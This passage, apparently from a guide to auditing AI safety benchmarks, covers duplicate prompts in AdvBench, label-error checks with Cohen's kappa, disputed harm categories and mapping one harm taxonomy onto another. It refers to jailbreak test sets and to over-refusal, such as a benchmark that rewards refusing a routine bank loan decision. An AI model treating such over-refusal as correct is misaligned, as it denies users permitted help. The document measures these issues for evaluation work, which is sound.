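| Second model | 35 of 500 (7.0%) | 35 of 461 (7.6%) |

The second model looks much safer on the full dataset because the dataset tests one weakness of the first model 40 times. The second model has the higher failure rate when the copies are counted only once.

A spreadsheet can find exact copies, but finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity and a threshold. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, merges exact copies, then converts each remaining query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It drops any query with a similarity of 0.85 or more to one it has already kept. This left 368 queries from real use, and a manual review cut them to 322 by removing mislabelled non-English queries and near-copies that the software had missed. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests how models handle requests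 with unclear intent, compares wording instead and drops prompts that score above 0.7 on Rouge-L, a measure of shared word sequences. Comparing wording can miss a thorough paraphrase, and comparing meaning can merge two different requests about the same crime, so the pairs just above and below the threshold are worth reading.

Grouping the copies is safer than deleting them. If the first model answered only 30 of the 40 copies, deleting 39 would make the result depend on which copy stayed. With G groups, where an item without copies is a group of one,

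failure rate = (sum over all groups of the share of prompts answered in each group) / G.

The group of copies then counts as 0.75 of a failure, and the rate is 23.75 / 461, still about 5.2%. Some copies are deliberate. OpenSafeIntent adds four paraphrases of each ambiguous prompt to test whether rewording changes a model's behaviour.

### Repetition in AdvBench

AdvBench is a set of 520 short harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 with a method for attacking models. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 prompts in it for bomb-making instructions. A model that complied only with these would have a failure rate of 4.6%, or 0.2% if the 24 were counted as one.

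Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair of AdvBench prompts. More than 45% of the prompts had a near-duplicate at a similarity of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. Removing the near-duplicates would shrink the dataset by a smaller share, because one prompt from each group would stay. For example, if those at 0.95 all came in pairs, the dataset would shrink by about 23%.

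At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This probably overstates the repetition, since short instructions about similar crimes resemble each other even when the requests differ. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge there is no accepted threshold. They work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company, which has an interest in finding fault with existing datasets. But AdvBench is public, so anyone can check the near-identical prompts.

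The copies matter less in a plain refusal test. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), Zou and colleagues found that models with safety training refused nearly all the unmodified prompts. A model that refuses everything scores zero with or without the copies. The copies start to affect the score once an attack gets a model to comply with some requests, and Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test such attacks.

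### Prompts that nobody could answer, or that anybody may

Souly and colleagues found other faults in earlier prompt sets. One set includes a request for a diagnosis "based on these symptoms" that lists no symptoms. Another includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no model is likely to have. A third, MaliciousInstruct, includes a question about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered it. Souly and colleagues attribute many of these faults to the use of language models to write prompts, although people wrote the set with the nuclear weapons request.

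Harmless prompts raise the failure rate, while unanswerable prompts lower it if the judge requires useful information, because no model can supply any.

For their own dataset, Souly and colleagues compared the usage policies of five providers and chose six categories that all of them prohibit. They collected 313 prompts, about 70% of them new and 10% from AdvBench. They checked that the prompts were distinct, that the latest models from major providers refused them, and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour.

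Selecting prompts that models already refuse makes sense for a jailbreak test, which measures whether an attack turns a refusal into an answer. It makes the dataset less suitable for measuring what models do without an attack, because the check would have excluded any harmful request that the latest models answered.

Souly and colleagues call HarmBench, a larger set from the same year, concurrent work, so it was not a response to these criticisms. It is much less repetitive than AdvBench. At the 0.85 threshold, Golchin and Wetter found a near-duplicate for 16% of HarmBench items, compared with about 89% for AdvBench, though the comparable figure for maths problems was only 3.5%.

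JailbreakBench, also from 2024, has 100 harmful requests. Young and Moody report that its makers wrote some themselves, took others from AdvBench and HarmBench, and removed duplicates. They paired each request with a harmless one on a similar subject, so a tester can also see whether a model refuses harmless requests. But they assigned the labels themselves and published no agreement statistic. Since JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT both reuse AdvBench prompts, anyone who runs several of these sets should also look for duplicates across them.

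Cleaner sets can still be too small to measure a model's behavior precisely. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that if a model answers 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true answer rate runs from 42% to 58%. Common safety sets have between 100 and 500 prompts, and many researchers use only part of one.

### Relabelling a random sample

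The next step is to have people label a random sample of items using the dataset's guideline, without seeing its existing labels. If 10 of 200 existing labels turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 9%. That is precise enough to decide whether a dataset needs cleaning, but not to rank it against another with an error rate of 7%.

Hiding the labels is harder with a set like AdvBench, in which every prompt is supposed to be harmful, because an auditor who knows this already knows each prompt's label. Mixing in harmless prompts on similar subjects solves the problem, and JailbreakBench's harmless requests could be used for this.

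Dataset makers seldom publish such checks. In May 2026, Young and Moody searched for prompt sets that test whether models refuse to write malicious code, and reviewed 13, including AdvBench and the relevant part of JailbreakBench. None reported Fleiss' kappa or a similar statistic for its labels. In AdvBench, the authors alone had decided what was harmful. (It isn't even clear who wrote the prompts: Young and Moody describe them as curated by hand, while Souly and colleagues say a language model generated them.)

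Several of the 13 sets have no human labels to compare. RedCode, for example, runs the code that a model writes and checks what it does, which may be more reliable than asking annotators. For MalwareBench, three experts did label 300 responses, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs about 80% of the time. ASTRA includes a written explanation of why each prompt is malicious, so an auditor can check the reasoning as well as the verdict.

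Young and Moody did not relabel any items, so their review shows that these labels are mostly unchecked, not that they are wrong. The review also contradicts itself on a smaller point, as it describes one release as gated but later says that none of the 13 has gated access. Anyone relying on the finding about kappa should check the original papers.

### Calculating Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement between old and new labels can mislead, because two people who label at random will agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two sets of labels:

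kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language* (2025), crowdworkers and ChatGPT labelled the same 209 comments. Each marked 83 as inappropriate, but they agreed on only 179 comments, which gives the following table.

| | ChatGPT: inappropriate | ChatGPT: appropriate |
|---|---|---|
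| Crowd: inappropriate | 68 | 15 |
| Crowd: appropriate | 15 | 111 |

The two sources agree on 179 of the 209 comments, or 85.6%. In each source, 83 comments (39.7%) are labeled inappropriate and 126 (60.3%) appropriate, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.397² + 0.603², or 52.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.856 − 0.521) / (1 − 0.521), or 0.70. Because the totals are identical, comparing them alone would not reveal the 30 disagreements.

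Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 comments from a Jigsaw dataset, nine of which were originally labelled offensive. Under their strictest rule, their labels matched the originals on 91 comments, the same number that a person would have matched by marking every comment as normal. Their published totals imply a kappa of only about 0.27, because only two comments were labelled offensive in both sets.

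Kappa is uninformative when one set of labels never varies. Every AdvBench prompt has the label "harmful", so observed and chance agreement are equal and kappa is zero, however good the prompts are. An auditor can instead calculate kappa between two new annotators, or include the harmless prompts in the calculation. OpenSafeIntent reports Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is more reliable when labels are unbalanced, and gets 1.00 on most questions. However, its annotators judged whether a given label was correct, and it is easier to agree with a given label than to choose the same one independently.

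People don't always agree with their own earlier labels either. Some members of Arhin's team labelled the same texts twice, at least a week apart. Those who gave each text a single label repeated it 91% of the time on average. A single auditor who disputes 9% of a dataset's labels may therefore have found only ordinary inconsistency.

### Plain errors and different definitions

For each disagreement, the auditor should check whether the old label is right under the dataset's own definition. If it isn't, the label is an error, as with a harmful label on one of the off-topic prompts in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. If the old label is right under that definition but wrong under the auditor's, the dataset has no error, though it may be the wrong dataset for the purpose. For some items, the definition or the context will leave the right label unclear. If a dataset has no definition,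 the auditor can call a label wrong only if no reasonable definition would support it.

Arhin and colleagues show how much the choice of labelling rule can matter. They labelled 100 texts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a dataset of offensive and biased posts, under three rules. Under the strict rule, a text was offensive if it contained an offensive word, including abbreviations such as "lmao". The relaxed rule also covered texts that only implied offence. Under the third rule, a text was offensive if it would still be offensive when written by a member of the group it mentions.

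| Rule | Agreement with the original labels |
|---|---|
| Strict | 54% |
| Relaxed | 86% |
| Written by a group member | 84% |

The annotators disputed 46% of the labels under the strict rule but only 14% under the relaxed rule. Most of the errors an auditor would have reported using only the strict rule therefore came from the rule itself. On the other two datasets, the choice of rule changed agreement by at most three percentage points. The samples were small and the researchers did the labelling, so the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight.

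*Digital Guardians* (2025) comes closer to measuring plain errors. Four annotators who already knew the guidelines of a German hate speech dataset relabelled 91 of its texts. Each annotator disagreed with the old labels on 16 to 26 texts (18% to 29%), but only five texts (5.5%) had an old label that all four considered wrong. Many of the other disagreements probably could not be resolved, since each annotator marked 18 to 45 texts as lacking enough context.

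The researchers estimate from those five errors that 78 to 96 of the test set's 1,592 labels may be wrong. That range is much too narrow, and seems to be the point estimate plus or minus 10%. A standard 90% interval for five errors in 91 texts runs from about 2% to 11%, or roughly 35 to 180 labels.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compares the labels in BeaverTails, ToxicChat and other datasets with verdicts from the paper's own system. In that system, language models generate arguments about whether a response breaks written policies, and another model produces the verdict. The version with the highest average accuracy matched the original labels on 75% of 180 BeaverTails items and 72% of 270 ToxicChat items.

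The system applied policies from MLCommons and OpenAI rather than the datasets' own guidelines, so its disagreement with a quarter of the labels does not mean that all of them are wrong. A disagreement may come from a difference of definition, an error in the dataset or a mistake by the system. Suleymanov and colleagues do report several cases in which they think human labellers missed a violation.

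Two of their examples, both from a dataset called JailJudge, show the two kinds of disagreement. In the first, a response that recommends cinnamon and raw egg as a home remedy for diabetes is labeled safe, which is an error under any definition that covers false medical advice. In the second, a model cheerfully agrees to write fake news that spreads panic, but the published excerpt contains no fake news. CourtGuard classifies this response as unsafe because its policy prohibits encouraging crime. The response would be safe under the definition by Yang and colleagues, which requires a harmful response to be useful to the wrongdoer.

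*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports a more favourable result for items from seven benchmarks, including BeaverTails, WildGuard and Aegis. Two language models relabelled the items under a stated policy without seeing the original labels. Their kappas against the mapped original labels were 0.89 and 0.87. Because the items are balanced between the two labels, these kappas mean that each model disputed only about 6% of the items. If the models applied each benchmark's own policy, most of these disagreements are labelling errors in the datasets or mistakes by the models. If they applied one policy to all seven, some of the disagreements reflect different definitions. The models may also have seen these public datasets in training, which would raise their agreement with the original labels.

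*PolyGuard* (2025) treats a prompt's label as dependent on the definition of harm. It notes that XSafety and MultiJail, two multilingual sets of prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, contain some innocuous prompts. It used GPT-4o to relabel both datasets, once under Llama Guard 3's policy and once under Aegis's, and kept both versions of the labels.

Category labels need their own check, even when the safe and unsafe labels are accurate. Before the release of *ATBench* (2026), a set of records of AI agents at work, two people reviewed every item and a third settled disagreements. They changed the safe or unsafe label on only five items, four of them from unsafe to safe, but corrected 64 labels for the source of the risk. Users could have calculated a usable overall rate without this audit, but they needed it to compare risk sources.

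### Recomputing the score

The first model in the invented example still has 24 failures among 461 distinct prompts. Suppose the auditor reads all 24 and finds that nine of the prompts are harmless under the dataset's own definition. Without those nine, the failure rate is 15 / 452, or 3.3%. The auditor also samples 100 of the 437 prompts that the model refused and finds two harmless ones, which suggests about nine among all 437. Removing these as well gives 15 / 443, or 3.4%.

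Harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful often turn up among the failures because models tend to answer them, so it makes sense to read every failure but only a sample of the refusals. When comparing models, the tester has to read the failures of each and remove the same prompts for all of them. Otherwise, the score will improve most for the model whose failures were checked most closely.

As models get safer, labeling errors account for a larger share of their measured failures. If 5% of a "harmful" set is harmless, a model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one has a failure rate of 5%, while a model that refuses everything has a rate of 0%.

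An auditor can correct plain errors and publish a list of the changes. Where the auditor and the dataset use different definitions, it is better to keep the old labels and report a second score under the new definition. This applies to AdvBench's questions about drugs, since Beyer and colleagues point out that the drugs are illegal only in some jurisdictions. Deleting these questions as mistakes would hide a decision about which harms to count.

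## Deciding which disputed categories count as harm

Some datasets leave out categories of harm that others include, such as copyright infringement, medical advice or swearing. A tester has to decide whether to count these disputed categories. The decision can more than triple a model's failure rate and change which of two models looks safer, even if every item has the right label.

### What six datasets include

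The table compares the category lists of six datasets. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sorts 510 harmful requests, 400 of them without images, into seven categories with subtypes. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. HEx-PHI, which Xie and colleagues list in their survey of earlier datasets, has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. "Yes" means that a list has a category or subtype for the topic, and "partly" means that the list covers only some of the topic.

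| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | Aegis | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Consensual adult content | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | No | Yes | No | Financial only | No | Yes |
| Political persuasion and elections | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Profanity | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
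| Animal abuse | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The Aegis column describes the first version. Nvidia added finer categories in the second, including copyright and unauthorised advice. MLCommons has also changed its list between versions, so anyone using the last two columns should check them against the current documentation.

A "no" means only that no category has that name. *BeaverTails* annotators could still put false legal advice under "Misinformation Re. ethics, laws and safety". MLCommons has a category for specialised advice but has left it out of some of its testing, so a "yes" doesn't guarantee test items.

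Two datasets with a "yes" may also count different things. Suppose a user asks for a truthful leaflet supporting a candidate for mayor. The leaflet probably counts as harm in both SORRY-Bench, whose category for promoting political beliefs explicitly covers help with campaign materials, and HEx-PHI, which has a category called "political campaigning". HarmBench puts election interference under misinformation, and one of its items asks for an email persuading a voter that Republicans stuffed ballot boxes, so a truthful leaflet would not belong there. The BeaverTails category "Controversial Topics, Politics", taken literally, includes the leaflet and ordinary political news coverage.

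Datasets also differ in how they treat adult content. HarmBench mentions only "graphic & age-restricted content", while SORRY-Bench separates explicit writing from advice on adult topics. Its advice category includes questions about how best to use dating apps.

### Where the lists come from

Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide for writing requests by hand. They wanted behaviours that "most reasonable people would not want a publicly available LLM to exhibit". They tried to remove requests that people often make for good reasons, such as how to insert custom DNA into a virus, which many students and researchers might need to know. Their seven categories roughly follow regulatory debates and lawsuits against AI companies, which may be why copyright is one of them.

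*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that HEx-PHI drew on policies from OpenAI and Meta. The BeaverTails team took its categories mainly from earlier research, and MLCommons relied on groups of experts.

Xie and colleagues started from about ten earlier datasets, including HarmBench and HEx-PHI. They split broad categories such as "illegal activities" into narrower ones, had GPT-4 sort the old items into the new categories, and reviewed whatever did not fit. Four of them repeated this until they all agreed the list needed no more changes.

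The category lists in HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench are not independent. OpenAI's policy influenced the first two directly, and SORRY-Bench through both of them. When all three include a category, their agreement may partly reflect a single decision by OpenAI.

### What company policies name

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) derives its harm categories from eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read every line themselves, without language models, and grouped the risks they found into 314 specific categories. They then grouped these into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four.

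The total of 314 overstates the level of detail, because 132 of the categories come from combining lists. The researchers created 60 by pairing each of 20 protected characteristics, such as age and religion, with each type of discriminatory activity. They created the other 72 by pairing types of privacy violation with types of personal data.

For the comparison between companies, the researchers arranged the 16 policies into 13 sets. The table shows how many sets explicitly name each category.

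| Category | Policy sets, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Harassment | 13 |
| Monetised sexual content | 12 |
| Violating specific rights, such as intellectual property | 7 |
| Offensive language | 2 |
| Non-consensual nudity | 1 |
| Disempowering workers | 0 |

These counts include only the harms that companies name in their policies, and a company may forbid others. Baidu's policy does not mention child sexual abuse material, but that does not mean Baidu permits it. Mistral names no political or economic harms and relies on a general ban on illegal content. Since copyright infringement is illegal in most countries, the count of seven probably understates how many companies object to it. Profanity is mostly legal, so the count of two is better evidence that companies tolerate it. The researchers left out Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba because their policies were too general to analyse.

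Companies can agree on a category without agreeing on what belongs in it. AIR 2024 divides harassment into 11 specific risks, including threats, trolling and cursing, and no single company's policy covers more than six of them.

### Legal and cultural differences

DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese companies, have the only policy sets that name offensive language. Theirs are also the only ones that forbid disrupting social order, a category that includes "subverting state power" and appears in Chinese regulations but not in the American or European ones. The researchers write that some of these requirements amount to censorship. The American rules stood out for protecting workers from AI, but they came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU's AI Act is the only one of the documents to address AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or economic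 situation.

Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States.

According to AIR 2024, all three jurisdictions address privacy violations, discrimination and advice in heavily regulated industries such as medicine and law. The paper counts seven shared categories but lists ten, so the exact total is uncertain. Translating a law into harm categories also takes judgement. AIR 2024 finds seven high-risk or unacceptable categories in the AI Act, while Zeng and colleagues, who use the same taxonomy, test 11.

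Laws and company policies are weaker evidence about culture, because they record what governments and companies forbid, not what people consider harmful. But some of SORRY-Bench's categories clearly depend on local attitudes, such as promoting a religion or promoting ethical beliefs like vegetarianism. A request for a leaflet inviting people to church would be ordinary in most of Europe, but some countries restrict missionary work by law.

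### When refusals follow a policy

A model may comply with a request because its developer allows the answer, in which case a poor safety score reflects a difference in policy. Xie and colleagues found signs of this when they sent SORRY-Bench's 440 requests to 56 models and measured each model's fulfilment rate, the share of requests it substantially helped with.

Claude and Gemini models refused nearly all of the ten requests for advice on adult topics. Most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also refused most of them, but GPT-4o answered most. OpenAI had published guidelines in May 2024 that allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica, and GPT-4o refused all ten requests for sexually explicit writing. A tester who counts adult advice as harmful would mark GPT-4o down for doing what its developer intended.

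Most models also gave advice that normally comes from a professional. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception and refused all 50 requests in the five advice categories. Xie and colleagues connect this with Google's guideline against inaccurate answers that could damage someone's health, safety or finances. A model that fulfilled all 50 of these requests and refused the other 390 would have a fulfilment rate of 11.4%. This is more than twice Claude 2.1's rate of 5.2%, even though the model would have refused every request about violence, fraud and terrorism.

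Other results fit this explanation less well. Zeng and colleagues wrote 5,694 prompts for the categories in AIR 2024 and tested 22 models. Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of prompts on average for most of the risks in Anthropic's policy, but they refused less than 20% of prompts asking for advice in regulated industries, which the policy also covers. Models from the same company can also differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which presumably had the same guidelines as Gemini 1.5 Flash, was better at refusing medical questions than legal ones.

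Part of the mismatch may come from treating a usage policy as a list of things a model should refuse. OpenAI's policy prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice "without review by a qualified professional". This rule governs how people use the model, so a clinic could follow it by having a doctor check each answer. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark treats the model as the whole system, although a real product may include human checks.

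A change in refusals after a change in policy can also be a coincidence. OpenAI removed military uses from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024, and Zeng and colleagues found that newer versions of GPT-3.5 refused fewer than 10% of military prompts. But one of those versions dates from November 2023, before the policy changed. The average refusal rate for risks in OpenAI's policies also fell, from above 60% in older versions to below 40% in the newest, so the low refusal rate for military prompts may be part of a general decline in refusals.

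On SORRY-Bench, GPT-3.5 even seems to have become stricter over that period. The June 2023 version fulfilled 27% of the benchmark's requests, the November 2023 version 11% and the January 2024 version 16%. The two benchmarks use different categories, prompts and judges, and the published totals do not show which of these differences explains the disagreement.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them and many of the policies. The results therefore show that a policy can affect a safety score, but not how current models treat any disputed category. The first place to look for newer results is the public leaderboard run by Zeng and colleagues. A tester who suspects a difference in policy should compare the answers with the policy in force when the model came out, and check whether that policy restricts what the model writes or what people do with it.

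### One category and two failure rates

In an invented example, a dataset has 400 items, of which 100 concern copyright. Model A complies with 60 of the copyright requests and 15 of the other 300. Model B complies with 5 of the copyright requests and 30 of the other 300.

| | Copyright only | All 400 items | Without copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 75 of 400 (18.75%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
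| Model B | 5 of 100 (5%) | 35 of 400 (8.75%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |

Model A's failure rate is more than double model B's if copyright counts as a harm, but half of model B's if it doesn't. A record company and a police force could reasonably prefer different models, and a single failure rate would mislead one of them.

The effect depends on the category's share of the items. If w is that share, c is the failure rate within the category and r is the failure rate on everything else, then

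overall failure rate = w × c + (1 − w) × r.

For model A, this gives 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 5% = 18.75%. In SORRY-Bench, only ten of the 440 requests concern intellectual property, so w would be 10 / 440. If model A behaved the same way there, its overall rate would be about 6.25%. The dataset's makers decide w when they choose how many items to write, and it need not reflect how serious or common the harm is.

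Copyright makes up the same share of HarmBench's text items, but Mazeika and colleagues score it differently from the other categories. In those categories, a model fails if it clearly tries to do what the user asked, even if its instructions or code would not work. For copyright, a program checks whether the response reproduces the protected text, allowing for slight differences. They check for reproduction because an attempt to copy a song is hard to distinguish from an attempt to write something similar.

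A model may therefore pass a copyright item because it has not memorised the song. Mazeika and colleagues found higher copyright failure rates in the largest models and suspect that smaller ones could not reproduce the texts. An average over all 400 items therefore partly rewards models for not having memorised the texts. Using a language model as the judge avoids this problem, but rewording the judge's prompt changed Zhang's results more for copyright than for any other category.

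### Choosing what to count

One option is to include any category that a credible policy forbids. The AIR-Bench dataset comes close to this, with prompts for all 314 categories in the AIR 2024 taxonomy. This approach covers more than earlier datasets did. Zeng and colleagues sorted the categories of those datasets into the taxonomy's 45 broader ones and found that HEx-PHI covered 23 and HarmBench only 12. Extra categories are also easier for users to handle than missing ones, because users can ignore results they don't need but can't recover results for a category that nobody tested.

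However, someone has to decide which policies are credible. A rule against subverting state power could make a model fail for criticising a government. Including categories broadly also makes some ordinary work count as a safety failure. In one AIR-Bench prompt, the model plays an assistant at a bank and has to decide on a $50,000 loan. The benchmark rewards refusal, although the bank may have bought the model to make such decisions.

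Others would count only harms that are widely agreed on. Mazeika and colleagues appeal to what most reasonable people would reject, and Souly and colleagues kept only categories that every provider they examined prohibits. A failure on such a dataset is hard to excuse as a difference of opinion, so this approach suits a minimum standard for all models.

But agreement between companies is a poor test of whether a harm is serious. Only one of the 13 policy sets names non-consensual nudity, yet few people would deny that a fake nude picture of a real person is harmful. Companies that offer only text models may not have thought of it. Agreement can also be less complete than it looks. Souly and colleagues chose sexual content as one of their categories, but OpenAI's guidelines of the same year allowed some of it.

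Xie and colleagues would let the people who deploy a model choose which categories count as harm. Some might accept legal advice from a model while others consider it too risky, and SORRY-Bench's narrow categories let each group select what it needs. Mazeika and colleagues also hope that developers will use HarmBench's categories for tailored tests. This is sensible for a decision about one product, because a school and a law firm have no reason to use the same list.

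Letting people choose which categories count as harm works less well for public comparisons, because a developer could see the results and then drop the categories where its model did worst. The people who choose are also often not the people who would be harmed. For instance, a website that publishes song lyrics has little reason to count copyright infringement as a harm, but songwriters might want it counted.

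For a published comparison, the best default is a main score for the widely accepted harms and a separate rate for each disputed category. Model A would then have a main failure rate of 5% and a copyright rate of 60%. If the tester also publishes the number of items in each category, readers who prefer another list of harms can calculate their own total. But separate rates can be imprecise because a category may have few items. SORRY-Bench has ten requests per category, so a model that complies with five has a rate of 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 80%.

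The tester still has to decide which categories belong in the main score. The tester should choose them before seeing any results, use the same ones for every model, and publish a reason for each category left out.

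## Mapping the labels of one dataset onto another

Testers often need several datasets to cover the harms they have decided to count, and each dataset has its own list of categories. A mapping is a table that matches the categories of one harm taxonomy to those of another. Matching categories by name takes only a few minutes but is unreliable. For example, "child abuse" in one list may look like a match for "child sexual exploitation" in another, but its definition also covers beatings.

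### Matching definitions

The first step is to collect the original definitions from both datasets. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, did this for 119 labels from 18 datasets of online abuse. They read the papers and guidelines, as well as a few items with each label to see how annotators had applied it. Reading the items helps most when the written definition gives little detail.

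The mapper then compares each category with the closest one in the target list and marks the kind of match.

| Match | What the target category covers | Example | What to do with the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same items | "Hate" to "hate", if both definitions list the same protected traits | Carry the label over |
| Broader | All of the original category and more | "Copyright violations" to "intellectual property", which also includes trademarks and patents | Carry the label over and accept the loss of detail |
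| Narrower | Only part of the original category | "Child abuse" to "child sexual exploitation" | Reread each item |
| Partial | Part of the original category, plus other things | "Offensive language" to "hate" | Reread each item |
| None | None of it | An attack style, such as role play, to any harm category | Leave the items outside |

The direction matters, because a "child sexual exploitation" label can safely become "child abuse", but not the reverse.

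The original label should stay in its own column so a reader who disagrees with a match can undo it. A second person should repeat the mapping without seeing the first version. With 14 categories, one disagreement changes the agreement rate by about seven percentage points, so a list of the disputed matches is more useful than a kappa score.

### From BeaverTails to AILuminate

The table below maps five BeaverTails categories to the closest AILuminate categories, which are called hazards. It paraphrases the BeaverTails definitions and the one-line hazard definitions in *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026). A mapping for actual use should start from MLCommons's full standard, which may cover some of the items in the last column.

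| BeaverTails category | Closest AILuminate hazard | Match | An item with no clear place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal abuse: cruelty to animals, including neglect | Violent crimes: help with violent crimes against people or animals | Partial | Advice to leave a dog alone for a week |
| Child abuse: physical, emotional or sexual harm to children, and neglect | Child sexual exploitation: help with the sexual abuse of minors, or depictions of it | Narrower | Advice to belittle a child every day |
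| Hate speech, offensive language: derogatory or disrespectful language about people | Hate speech: hatred, incitement or discrimination based on protected attributes | Partial | Calling the user a halfwit |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice: prejudice or unfair treatment based on traits such as race or gender | Hate speech, as above | Partial | A flattering stereotype about a nationality |
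| Non-violent unethical behaviour: lying, cheating or manipulation | Non-violent crimes: help with crimes such as theft, fraud or property damage | Partial | A made-up excuse for missing work |

None of the five matches is exact, and the mapping loses some distinctions. Instructions for beating a child and for poisoning a dog both become "violent crimes", so a tester can no longer report them separately. A religious slur and a call to stop an ethnic group from renting flats have different labels in BeaverTails but the same label in AILuminate.

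Matching categories by name would cause more serious errors. No hazard is named after animals, so someone matching only names would leave out animal abuse, even though the definition of violent crimes includes it. The made-up excuse would be labeled a crime because the names of its original category and the crime category both begin with "non-violent".

A mapping error in the child abuse category can distort a model's score. Suppose a dataset has 40 child abuse items: 20 about beatings, 10 about sexual abuse, and 10 about neglect or belittling. A model gives harmful answers to all 20 items about beatings and refuses the rest. If the tester maps the whole category to "child sexual exploitation", the model appears to fail on 50% of child sexual exploitation items, even though it refused all 10 items about sexual abuse.

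BeaverTails annotators could give one item several categories, which reduces how much someone mapping the labels has to reread. An item labelled both "child abuse" and "sexually explicit, adult content" probably belongs under child sexual exploitation, so they can start with items like this. This works only if the file still contains all the original labels.

### Merging and renaming

Researchers who study online abuse have often avoided these comparisons by merging labels, as Fortuna and colleagues did with "hate speech" and "offensive" in Davidson's dataset of tweets.

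Merging labels is sometimes the best option available. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues describe a Twitter dataset by Toraman and colleagues in which "hate speech" covers only threats and incitement to violence, while humiliation, discrimination and insults count as "offensive language". Three other datasets classify all of these as hate speech. A tweet that humiliates a religious group is therefore labelled "offensive language" in Toraman's dataset but would be labelled hate speech in the other three. Merging Toraman's two labels brings them closer to the other datasets' labels, but the merged class no longer separates threats from insults. It needs a new name, because calling it "hate speech" would hide the merge.

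A second shortcut is to rename one label as another, such as "abusive" as "offensive", because the mapper can't tell their definitions apart. Two definitions can look alike because both are vague, so their similarity is weak evidence that the labels match.

Annotators working from identical definitions can still label the same post differently if they have different labels to choose from. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* covers two sets of Hausa posts that show this. Annotators labelled each post in AfriHate as hateful, abusive or neutral, and each post in HOC as offensive or not. Renaming AfriHate's "abusive" label to "offensive" would therefore combine a class that excludes hateful posts with one that includes them. Anyone mapping labels between datasets should record which options the annotators had.

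Mapping can even reverse a label. In CAD, a set of Reddit posts, replies that challenge abuse count as non-abusive even if they contain hateful language. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues count any harmful language as abusive, whatever the writer's intention. A hateful reply to a racist would therefore change from non-abusive to abusive if someone moved it from CAD to their scheme.

### Six categories for three languages

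*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, a study from August 2026, examined which harms the available data cover in Hausa, Swahili and French. It had to compare 21 resources that used at least ten non-equivalent labelling schemes, from three-way hate scales to lists of twelve hazards.

The researchers chose six target categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. They wrote a working definition of each category and mapped a label to it only if the label's own definition fitted. If a label covered two categories, they recorded it under both and flagged the split, as with HOC's "offensive", which includes both hate speech and harassment. They left a label unmapped if it fitted none of the six. They recorded every decision beside the label's original wording.

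The third rule excluded some serious work from the coverage table. LSR, a small set of Hausa prompts, covers physical violence against individuals, but the study's extremism category requires ideological or communal violence. A set of Kiswahili tests from Kenya's AI safety institute covers fraud and information leaks by AI agents, which also fit none of the six categories. The researchers discuss these tests separately because readers who hear that a national institute ran tests in Kiswahili might assume they covered hate speech or self-harm.

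An unmatched label can also mean that the target list lacks a category. The six categories do not cover ordinary violence, fraud or privacy violations, so a tester who wants to test for those needs a different list. Forcing LSR into "extremism" would have filled a gap in the table without adding any data on extremism.

The mapping is less reliable than the rules behind it. The study defines harassment as abuse directed at an individual, yet its examples of harassment labels include "obscene" from a Jigsaw dataset, and a comment can be obscene without being directed at anybody. The rules also don't distinguish broader from narrower matches, so this match appears as good as any other. One person assessed each language within a dataset, and nobody independently repeated the full set of assessments. The researchers acknowledge this, and also acknowledge that they did not check the mapping against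 native speakers' judgement. They kept the original labels, so others can still carry out both checks.

### What goes into "Others"

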